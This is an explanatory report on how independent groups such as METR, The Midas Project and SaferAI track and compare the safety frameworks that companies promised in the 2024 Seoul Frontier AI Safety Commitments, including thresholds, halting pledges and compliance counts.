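# Independent Ratings and Trackers of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

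## The Seoul pledges and the groups that check them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Britain and South Korea co-hosted the summit, six months after Britain held the first in the series at Bletchley Park. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would test its most capable models for severe risks and at what point it would hold a model back. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

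Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China, and two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called this spread of countries a world first. Four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, three days before the frameworks were due, bringing the total to twenty. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that they were Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

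Signing created no legal duty for the companies, and the text contains no penalty for a company that does nothing. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledges in the same press release but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Four developers had already agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access. When Computer Weekly asked the British ministry in charge whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

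### The eight paragraphs

The text consists of a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and a few definitions. AGORA, a public database of AI governance documents, has a plain-text copy titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the preamble, the companies promise to show that they are keeping the commitments by publishing a framework focused on severe risks. The framework is therefore both a commitment itself and the main evidence outsiders have for checking the others. The companies also affirm a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its failures), protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. These practices are listed outside the numbered paragraphs and have no deadline.

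The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the text defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so the threshold rises as the leading models improve. A signatory whose models are well behind the leaders could argue that it has nothing to assess, though the promise to publish a framework includes no such exception.

Outcome 1 (paragraphs I to V) is about identifying and managing risk. Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. Under paragraph II, the core of the scheme, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and monitors how close its models have come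 to them. The company should explain how it set the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk, or by the model's safeguards and setting, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Under paragraph III, the company explains how it will choose and apply measures that keep risk within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing unreleased weights. Under paragraph IV, it sets out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It continues development or deployment only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and it does not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard can achieve that. Under paragraph V, it promises to keep improving its ability to do all of this, and to follow and contribute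 to emerging standards.

The promise to stop, in paragraph IV, is the strongest in the document and the one under the most pressure today. In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It is unclear whether such a change breaks the Seoul commitments. The preamble treats paragraphs I to VIII as the companies' approaches to the three outcomes, and lets those approaches change if the company publicly explains why. On a generous reading, a company could drop even the promise to stop if it gave such an explanation. On a stricter reading, a company that would no longer stop in any circumstances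 fails outcome 1, because it has ceased to manage the risk.

Companies also kept considerable discretion elsewhere. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, qualifying the commitments to assess risk around training, take account of evaluation results, consult home governments about thresholds, and give trusted outsiders information that the public does not get. This wording leaves a company free not to act. Each company also writes its own thresholds and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is probably more important. Judging what the promise is worth at a given company therefore requires looking at how that company makes decisions, the subject of paragraph VI.

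Paragraph VI is a single sentence and the whole of outcome 2. The companies undertake to keep the promises in paragraphs I to V. As part of this, they agree to set up "internal accountability and governance frameworks", to keep these under review, and to give the work clear owners and "sufficient resources". (A governance framework here is an internal arrangement for who decides what, not the safety framework that a company publishes.) The sentence does not mention a board of directors, a chief risk officer or internal audit, meaning a unit that tests whether a company's controls work and is independent of the people it examines. It also does not define when resources are sufficient. A company with one manager and a small staff in charge could claim to have complied, as could one with a board risk committee and its own auditors. A checker needs a standard from elsewhere to distinguish them.

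Outcome 3 concerns openness. In paragraph VII, companies promise to tell the public how they are implementing paragraphs I to VI, including the internal arrangements in paragraph VI. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Each company decides for itself whether this exception applies, but it should still share the more detailed material with "trusted actors", such as its home government or an appointed body.

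Under paragraph VIII, companies commit to explain "how, if at all," outsiders (governments, academics, civil society or the public) are involved in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety framework, and their adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involves no outsiders in its risk assessments can meet this commitment by saying so.

### Frameworks and capability thresholds

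A framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research nonprofit that works on the safety of frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, the year before the Seoul summit, and a company first piloted such a policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Three of the original signatories already had a framework when they signed. The first edition of *Common Elements* (2024) covered all three: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The other thirteen companies were in effect promising to write their own.

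On the day of the pledges, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, wrote in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024) that the companies "commit to make responsible scaling policies", using Anthropic's name for such documents. Part of him thought this was the best possible commitment short of every company signing up to one specific policy. The lack of a shared policy turned out to matter, because companies that write their own policies can write very different ones.

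Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. This help is measured against what the same novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI withholds a model at this level from release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and applies security controls while development continues. At a higher level, "Critical", safeguards must be in place during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

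A model that crosses a capability threshold is therefore intolerable, in the sense of paragraph II, only if it lacks the extra safeguards. The company tests the model, compares the results with the description of the threshold, and strengthens its protections if the two match. Each step leaves room for judgement. Test results seldom settle whether help to a novice is "meaningful", and "sufficiently" is not quantified, so a framework can be specific about the danger and still leave open how much protection is enough.

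### The four checkers

The governments gave no official body the job of checking whether companies kept these promises. The Paris summit would have been the obvious occasion for a review, but *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, accused the summit of "boosterism" and of abandoning the caution of the earlier meetings. Even *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' digital technology agency, the ITU, cites a volunteer civil society tracker on what followed the deadline.

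The Midas Project, an American watchdog nonprofit, uses its Seoul Commitment Tracker to assess whether each company kept the promise as worded. The tracker has a separate entry for every original signatory, and The Midas Project (2025) publicised it nine days after the deadline. The group accepts no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, nor money from their leaders. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, came from the animal-welfare movement. In an early appeal for funds, he reported relying mainly on individual donors, plus a $31,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He wrote that some institutions found the work hard to support because it was so adversarial.

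METR compares the frameworks to find what they have in common. It collects the published documents, sorts their contents by element, and sets the companies' wording side by side. It does not grade the frameworks, and its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes a notice that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance. METR introduced the concept that the companies adopted, and its founder, Beth Barnes, praised the Seoul commitments in the UK government's press release as a step towards agreed "red lines", so METR is not a detached observer.

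SaferAI, a French nonprofit that started in 2023, rates frameworks against risk management standards. Its founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME (Chow, 2024) that the ratings were meant to develop a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk. By July 2025 the method had grown to 65 criteria, each scored from 0 to 100%, Semafor reported. SaferAI also helps write standards, including the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Although it rates companies on what they disclose, SaferAI cannot publish a detailed list of its own funders, according to a grantmaker's note on the funding site Manifund, which says the money comes from several institutional and private funders in the AI safety field.

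AI Lab Watch is by far the smallest of the four. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, launched it three weeks before the Seoul summit and described it as unincorporated, unfunded, unaffiliated and run by him alone. He wanted to know what companies had promised and what they were doing, and he tracked these separately, with a page that lists commitments and an unconnected scorecard that grades companies on their safety practices. He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. When he announced the list of commitments, he argued that a company that identifies a good action should announce it as well as take it, partly because the announcement makes the company more likely to follow through. Where a measure would be costly and useless for one company acting alone, he suggested that the company promise to act once it is assured that all the other frontier developers will do the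 same.

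## Checking whether a company published what it promised

The frameworks promised in the Seoul pledge were due on 10 February 2025, and the simplest question was which companies had published one. To answer it, a checker rewrites the pledge as a list of items that a company either has or lacks, then looks for each item in the company's public documents. Writing the list requires judgement because a single paragraph of the pledge can contain several promises, and a company can keep some of them without leaving public evidence.

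### Splitting a paragraph into items

Paragraph II, on thresholds, contains at least eight separate promises.

| What the company promised | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable | Yes, by reading the framework |
| Explain how it arrived at them | Yes, by reading the framework |
| Give specific examples of situations that would cross them | Yes, by reading the framework |
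| Define them so that one can tell whether a model has crossed them | Yes, though readers will disagree about vague wording |
| Keep them in line with international agreements its home government has joined | In part, after deciding which agreements are relevant |
| Assess whether a model has crossed a threshold | Only where the company publishes its results |
| Monitor how close a model has come | Seldom, since companies can do this entirely in private |
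| Take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate" | Not unless one side discloses it |

A company can earn the first four ticks as soon as it publishes, before it has tested any models. The last three depend on work done inside the company or in private meetings. If a checker drops those three, the remaining ticks measure how well a company writes. Keeping them means deciding how to score a company that says nothing about this work, because one that quietly consulted its government will look the same as one that never did.

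Even when a company's threshold is public, a checker needs a rule for what counts. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article by Brittney Gallagher in The Midas Project's newsletter, gives the example of xAI, which said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Anyone who can run the test can tell whether a model has crossed that threshold. OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful" help to a novice is much harder to apply, and a strict checker might not give the company credit for it. But xAI's threshold isn't necessarily better, because a score on one honesty test may be a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous. A checklist that rewards precision will give credit for a precise threshold even if it measures the wrong thing.

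### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project released its Seoul Commitment Tracker on the day of the deadline. The tracker breaks the promise into five components, assesses each of the sixteen original signatories on them, and gives letter grades. According to The Midas Project's press release, ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to fulfil every component in public. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

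According to the ITU's summary of the same tracker, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. These figures agree with the press release, since the last two groups add up to the ten companies that missed something.

They also fit what is known about which companies had published. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had put out at least a draft framework by the deadline. The other six were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, IBM and Samsung. These six probably fell short of the pledge and received an F, although the press release doesn't name the companies that got an F. If so, The Midas Project gave no credit for the documents that IBM and Samsung had published, which other checkers have treated differently. Meta and xAI would then be among the four that partly met the pledge, because both had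 published something.

The ITU's count of six companies that "fully met" the pledge is generous. The press release also reported that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete across all the companies, with OpenAI and Microsoft as examples, and on a strict reading of paragraph II, a vague threshold breaks the pledge. The tracker seems to have given companies credit for having thresholds at all and then marked them down for quality in the letter grade, which would explain how six companies could fulfil every component while none of them scored above a B-.

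Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, told readers not to take the grades too seriously. He described the report card as one opinionated take on how good the commitments were on paper and, where there was evidence, in practice. Each grade therefore combines whether the company published a framework, how good the framework is, and in some cases whether the company follows it, so two companies could get the same grade for quite different reasons. The count of missed components is more reliable because readers can check it against the company's framework. For the same reason, the F grades are more informative than the difference between, say, a C and a B-, which depends on how Johnston and his colleagues weighed one weakness against another.

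Johnston was less cautious about the overall picture, which he found much worse than he had hoped in both compliance and quality. He saw little urgency and thought the policies differed mainly in how vague they were. Supporters of frameworks had expected companies to compete on safety to win talent and public trust, or to try out practices that governments could later write into law. Johnston planned to update the tracker as companies published or revised their policies, so a grade from February 2025 applies to the version of the policy available that month.

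Some of the published documents also raise the question of how conditional a policy can be before it stops being a commitment. In the framework it released shortly before the deadline, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike the conditional promises that Stein-Perlman had suggested, Google's wording doesn't oblige the company to act even if all the others do. Both companies published a framework by the deadline, so a checker who asks only about publication has to give both credit.

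### Twenty signatories, twelve frameworks

METR's count covers all twenty signatories, not only the original sixteen. Its index has one list of companies with a published policy and another of companies without one. IBM and Samsung are in neither list, but a short note covers them. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements* names the same twelve companies with published policies as the index.

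| Signatory | Country | Document in METR's index |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| Anthropic | United States | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google | United States | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Magic | United States | AGI Readiness Policy |
| Meta | United States | Frontier AI Framework |
| Microsoft | United States | Frontier Governance Framework |
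| Nvidia | United States | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |
| OpenAI | United States | Preparedness Framework |
| xAI | United States | Risk Management Framework |
| Cohere | Canada | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Naver | South Korea | AI Safety Framework |
| IBM | United States | Set apart: a summary of existing governance practices |
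| Samsung | South Korea | Set apart: an on-device AI safety framework |
| Inflection AI | United States | None |
| Mistral AI | France | None |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None |
| 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI | China | None |

A document's title is a poor guide to whether it qualifies. METR counts Nvidia's document, which is called a risk assessment, but not Samsung's, which is called a safety framework. To qualify under the pledge, a document must deal with severe risks from frontier models, and IBM's and Samsung's documents each seem to miss a different half of that requirement.

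METR describes IBM as having summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for managing severe risks. It is probably fairest to give IBM some credit for openness about its internal arrangements but none for a framework. Part of the purpose of paragraph VII is to have companies explain publicly who governs AI inside them. The companies didn't promise a particular format for the framework, but the preamble ties it to severe risks, and readers can't tell from a general description of good governance at what point IBM would hold a model back. A checklist with separate items can record this distinction, unlike a simple list of publishers.

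Samsung's document covers AI that runs directly on devices such as phones, and models that small are unlikely to count as frontier AI. The policy may well be sensible for the products Samsung sells, but the Seoul commitments don't cover those models. If Samsung has no frontier models, it could reply that it had nothing else to write about.

Inflection AI or the Technology Innovation Institute might say the same, with some justification. But a company far behind the leaders can still publish a short document explaining how it would notice that it was catching up and what it would do then. METR has drafted an example for such companies, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, as an illustration rather than a recommendation.

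Other writers have counted METR's two undecided cases, IBM and Samsung, as failures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not honoured the promise to publish. Since twelve had published, the eight must be METR's six plus these two. The totals differ because of a disagreement about two documents, and no company published or withdrew anything between the two counts.

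Late publication also changes the count. An older copy of METR's index lists eleven published policies instead of twelve. At that point Nvidia had no policy, and xAI's was marked "Draft". Neither company published a finished framework by the deadline, though Nvidia has some excuse because it signed only three days before. The share of companies that complied therefore depends on choices a checker makes before counting, such as whether to accept late frameworks.

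| What the checker counts | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks by December 2025, with IBM and Samsung as missing | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| The same, with IBM and Samsung as published | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| The same, leaving IBM and Samsung out altogether | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Finished frameworks by the deadline, with IBM and Samsung as missing | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Original signatories only, frameworks by December 2025 | 10 of 16 | 63% |
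| Original signatories only, finished frameworks by the deadline | 9 of 16 | 56% |
| Original signatories that met every component, in The Midas Project's judgement | 6 of 16 | 38% |

Among all twenty signatories, how a checker treats IBM and Samsung changes the compliance rate by ten percentage points, as does how it treats lateness. The rate drops more in the last row, which requires the document to contain what the company promised, not just to exist. Depending on the criteria, it can be accurate to say either that most companies complied or that most failed in February 2025.

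Nine of the eleven American signatories had a framework by the end of 2025, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. None of the three Chinese companies had published one, but five of the eight companies without a qualifying framework come from other countries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before they signed, so several of the American companies would very likely have had one anyway. The pledge's effect is easier to see at companies such as G42, Cohere and Amazon, which published around the deadline, although nobody can say what they would have done without it.

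### Drafts, revisions and new laws

xAI shows why a tick needs a date next to it. Its draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, and yet it was enough for an entry in METR's index. xAI (2025) replaced it on 20 August, six months after the deadline, with a fuller document that covers malicious use and loss of control and sets out numerical thresholds. The next edition, which xAI (2025) dated 30 December, has a new name, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and a new sentence near the top declaring that it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A further edition from xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026. A checker who looked in March 2025 would have found a company with hardly any policy. One who looked in September would have found a company that had complied late.

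California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice places similar obligations on companies that sign it. A company that publishes its first framework in 2026 may therefore be obeying a law rather than keeping the promise it made in Seoul, and outsiders will often be unable to tell which. Governments have taken up the idea that voluntary frameworks could serve as a trial run for regulation, but Gallagher complains that legislators left the substance of the frameworks to the companies. She also considers SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation far too small to deter companies of this size.

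A law can also leave a company with two documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. According to Gallagher, the document written for the law is much thinner and attaches no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. Either document counts as a published framework, but the results of checking its components depend on which one is used. The Seoul promise is better tested against the voluntary policy, because Anthropic had it in place when it signed, but a checker should name the document and version used.

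METR's roster shows the position in December 2025, so it is not good evidence that Mistral AI or Zhipu AI still lacks a framework in late 2026, particularly now that some laws require one. Scores from elsewhere don't settle the question either. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and received a failing grade, but a failing grade in that index doesn't show that a company has published nothing. xAI also failed, although by then it had published and revised its framework several times, and so did the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments.

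Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) for the finding that twelve companies published or updated a framework during 2025. This is a different count from METR's twelve, which covers signatories that had published a framework at any time, including Naver, whose framework dates from 2024. The two groups surely overlap, but they aren't necessarily the same companies.

### The same method on an earlier pledge

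Researchers have used the same approach on the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House from July 2023 onwards. Seven companies made them initially, and nine more joined over the following year. Ten of them also signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Most of the good practices in the Seoul preamble, which AGORA reproduces, were already in the White House commitments, including red-teaming and the protection of model weights. A study of the White House commitments therefore covers part of the Seoul text that a count of frameworks leaves out.

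Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little above 50%. The companies scored worst by far on the commitment to protect model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

The eleven companies that scored zero had told the public nothing that earned a point, but they may still protect their models. Stolen weights would be a commercial disaster for most of them, so they have strong reason to guard the weights whether or not they promised to. Some secrecy about security is sensible, since a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. But a company can name the security standard it follows, or the outside firm that tested it, without revealing much, so the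 low scores do reflect a choice about disclosure. Wang and colleagues similarly recommended that companies making public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

Their rubric has an advantage over The Midas Project's letter grades because it gives a separate percentage for each commitment, so readers can see where a low total comes from. The Seoul pledge is easier to check than the White House one because companies agreed to publish a particular kind of document by a particular date. A company that published nothing by then had broken its promise, whatever it was doing in private. The White House commitments did not require such a document, so a company that disclosed nothing about its security might still have been keeping its word.

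## Comparing what the frameworks contain

Twelve signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares their contents. METR sets the companies' wording side by side, usually with page numbers, and marks each recurring part as present or absent in each framework. In a footnote to the latest edition, METR calls the report "descriptive, not prescriptive".

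### How METR arrived at nine elements

In the first edition, from August 2024, METR found eight components that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all shared. Anthropic revised its policy that October, and METR published an updated edition in November.

By March 2025 there were twelve frameworks, and METR checked whether the nine newer ones contained the elements it had already found in the first three. Its list of elements grew to nine because METR split the promise to halt into one for development and one for deployment. The fourth edition, dated 9 December 2025, kept the nine elements, took account of newer versions of some frameworks, and added extracts from Californian and European rules.

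No 2026 edition seems to have come out. METR's *Featured Research* page lists work up to September 2026, and its entry for the report still describes an analysis of twelve frameworks. The marks for Anthropic and xAI may well be out of date. METR marked version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but its *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1, and xAI has since issued two more editions of its framework.

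METR built its list from what the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks had in common, so those three companies were bound to do well on it. A newer framework gets no credit for any good idea that those three lacked.

### The counts

The figures below are out of twelve frameworks.

| Element | What METR looks for | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards | 9 | 9 |
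| Model weight security | Measures that keep unauthorised people from getting the weights | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access, or changes to the model, that prevent unauthorised use of dangerous abilities | 11 | 12 |
| Halting deployment | A commitment to stop deploying if dangerous abilities appear before adequate safeguards do | 8 | 9 |
| Halting development | The same commitment for development | 7 | 8 |
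| Capability elicitation | An intention to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate them | 7 | 7 |
| Evaluation frequency | Concrete timelines for when and how often to test | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of how the company carries out its policy | 10 | 12 |
| Policy updates | An intention to revise the policy periodically | 12 | 12 |

Some of these elements correspond to promises in the Seoul text. Paragraph II requires thresholds. Of the twenty signatories, twelve published a framework, and nine of those set capability thresholds in METR's judgement. The other three are Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. In paragraph IV, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below the threshold. Eleven frameworks contain at least one half of that promise, but only six contain both. METR doesn't present its marks as a test of compliance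 with the Seoul commitments, and the Seoul text allows other kinds of thresholds. Still, the drop from twelve to six suggests that the number of published frameworks overstates how closely the companies have followed the Seoul text.

Capability elicitation is the least common element, but without it a company can write a sensible threshold and fail to notice when a model crosses it. A model that refuses dangerous requests during a test can look harmless, although someone might later get around the refusals or retrain the model to stop refusing. A tester who doesn't give the model good tools and prompts will also underestimate it. OpenAI therefore commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, and to treating any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Microsoft commits to scaling its testing effort up to the resources a real attacker would have. Magic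 and xAI have thresholds but no mark for elicitation, which breaks no Seoul promise because the text of the commitments doesn't mention it.

METR's table goes element by element, but a reader can rearrange it by company.

| Company | Elements present | Elements absent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment, elicitation |
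| xAI | 6 | Halting development, elicitation, evaluation frequency |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, elicitation |
| Nvidia | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, elicitation, evaluation frequency |
| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds, halting deployment, halting development, elicitation, evaluation frequency |

It would be a mistake to read this as a league table. Adding up the marks treats a promise to stop training a dangerous model as equal to a promise to revise the document now and then. Cohere's low total also has a partial explanation, which is that it wrote its framework mainly about risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. Most of METR's elements presuppose that the company is worried about catastrophe. (Whether such a document is what Cohere promised in Seoul is a fair question, since the pledge is about severe risks.)

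The six companies at the top also differ a good deal. Meta and G42 each cover two areas of danger, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Meta includes chemical weapons in the second. Google DeepMind covers five: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that undermine human control. Each of the three gets the same single mark for thresholds.

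A company can also narrow its framework without reducing the number of elements it is credited with. In March 2025 METR listed persuasion among the dangers that OpenAI tracked, along with nuclear and radiological weapons. By December OpenAI had replaced its framework with one that no longer tracked persuasion and that moved nuclear and radiological threats to a second list of subjects for further research, which have no thresholds. There may be good reasons for both changes, but OpenAI was still credited with nine elements.

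### What counts as present

The passages on halting development vary the most in how firmly the companies commit. METR quotes all eight companies that have a mark for this element. The passages can be broken down by what would trigger a halt, what the company would do, and when it could resume development.

| Company | What sets off the halt | What the company undertakes | When it can resume |
|---|---|---|---|
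| Microsoft | It identifies a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate | Pause development and deployment | When mitigation practices have caught up with the risk |
| G42 | It can't reach the security level the model needs | Pause further development of the model's capabilities | Not stated, presumably on reaching that level |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | A model in training matches one that needs stronger security, and that security isn't ready | Pause training | When the security is in place and Anthropic has established that it is sufficient |
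| OpenAI | A model reaches the "Critical" threshold | Halt further development | When OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the standard |
| Meta | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Stop development | When it has identified adequate mitigations |
| Magic | A model passes a score on coding tests before Magic has tests for dangerous capabilities | Halt further model development | When those tests are ready |
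| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Not stated; it gives examples of when the risk of continuing is acceptable | Not applicable |
| Nvidia | "When necessary" | Have "mechanisms to pause development" | Not stated |

Microsoft and Nvidia get the same mark, although Microsoft's wording is among the firmest. Microsoft decides for itself when a risk is "sufficiently" mitigated, but it would clearly break its promise if it identified a risk it couldn't mitigate and kept training. Nvidia's promise is hard to break because it names no danger that would trigger a pause, so the company could keep training in almost any situation and maintain that a pause wasn't necessary.

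Google DeepMind's mark is more surprising because the company has all nine elements. In the passage that METR quotes, Google lists conditions under which it would consider the risk acceptable for further development. One is that its security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities. If the whole industry protected its models badly, Google could meet this condition by doing no worse. The conditions suggest that Google would stop if it met none of them, but it doesn't say so there, and it offers them only as examples.

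Meta's promise is also conditional. If a model seems able to carry out a catastrophic scenario, Meta pauses and looks for other barriers that would prevent the catastrophe in practice. If it finds any, it revises its scenarios and reassesses the model. This is reasonable if the barriers are real, but it lets Meta respond to a crossed threshold by changing it.

A missing mark can make a framework look weaker than it is. Amazon has no mark for halting development in METR's table, but it commits not to deploy a model that crosses a threshold until it has put adequate safeguards in place. That is much firmer than Nvidia's sentence about development, yet a reader who looked only at that row would think Nvidia the more cautious of the two.

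Changes in METR's own marks suggest that much depends on how the reader interprets a framework. Seven marks changed between March and December 2025. xAI, which had replaced its draft, gained marks for halting deployment and accountability and lost its mark for evaluation frequency. Nvidia gained marks for halting development and accountability, Cohere for deployment mitigations, and Meta for evaluation frequency. But the index METR kept at the time shows updates only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. METR seems to have reread the same documents from Nvidia, Cohere and Meta more generously.

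Without those four changes, the total would have risen from 84 marks to 85 instead of 89, so most of the apparent improvement over those nine months probably came from the marking. Differences of one or two marks between companies don't mean much either.

METR prints the passages, so anyone who doubts a mark can check the wording, which is harder with a letter grade. Readers can't tell from the marks alone whether a promise is firm or vague. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which uses scores instead, found commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether companies had kept them.

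### Why the law appears beside the quotations

In the December edition, METR follows the quotations on each element with any matching passages from the European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the Seoul commitments with these rules and found that all three share a core that includes risk assessment, risk mitigation and transparency.

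Comparing the frameworks has practical value because a company's wording can now have legal force. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for staff at AI companies, a developer counts as large if it had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and has either used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model or begun a training run of that size. Signatories of the European code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have had to follow it since August 2025, and enforcement is due to start in August 2026. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

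The difference between Microsoft's sentence and Nvidia's matters more under a law like SB 53 than it did when both were voluntary. A regulator could hold a company to a promise like Microsoft's but would struggle to show that a company had broken one like Nvidia's. Unfortunately, this gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer the looser version.

The legal extracts also give readers a legal standard to compare the companies' wording with, which METR's marks don't provide. The European code requires measurable thresholds, including at least one that the model hasn't reached yet. It also requires elicitation to be at least state of the art, and it allows a company to continue developing a model only if the risks are acceptable. SB 53 mostly requires a company to describe its approach. METR quotes no passage from SB 53 for halting development or capability elicitation, the two least common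 elements. Most of the frameworks are older than the law, so it didn't cause those gaps in the frameworks, but it probably won't close them.

METR warns against treating a gap between a framework and the rules as a violation. METR may have overlooked a passage, the rules may not apply to the company, or the company may keep separate documents for compliance, as Anthropic does. Some rules were also not yet in force when the December edition came out. SB 53 took effect about three weeks later, on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

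### METR's stake in the frameworks

METR proposed the kind of document it is comparing. It has also advised companies on writing them, and offers help to any developer that wants it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments and given it access to their models. The first four companies' frameworks contain all nine elements, and Amazon's contains eight. METR doesn't name G42 or Microsoft as a partner in those pilots, but their frameworks also contain all nine, which is some evidence against favouritism.

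METR says that listing a document in its index isn't an endorsement, and it hopes the index will make "dialogue, comparison, and critique" easier. The index also linked to a Federation of American Scientists article on the frameworks' shortcomings, including underspecified thresholds. METR says it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access and computing credit.

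These answers address fairly well the worry that METR might rate its partners too generously, especially since readers can check the quotations. They do less to address METR's influence on what the companies wrote. Some of the resemblance among the twelve frameworks is probably due to METR's advice, and some to later companies copying the first three, so the resemblance doesn't show that twelve companies independently arrived at good practice.

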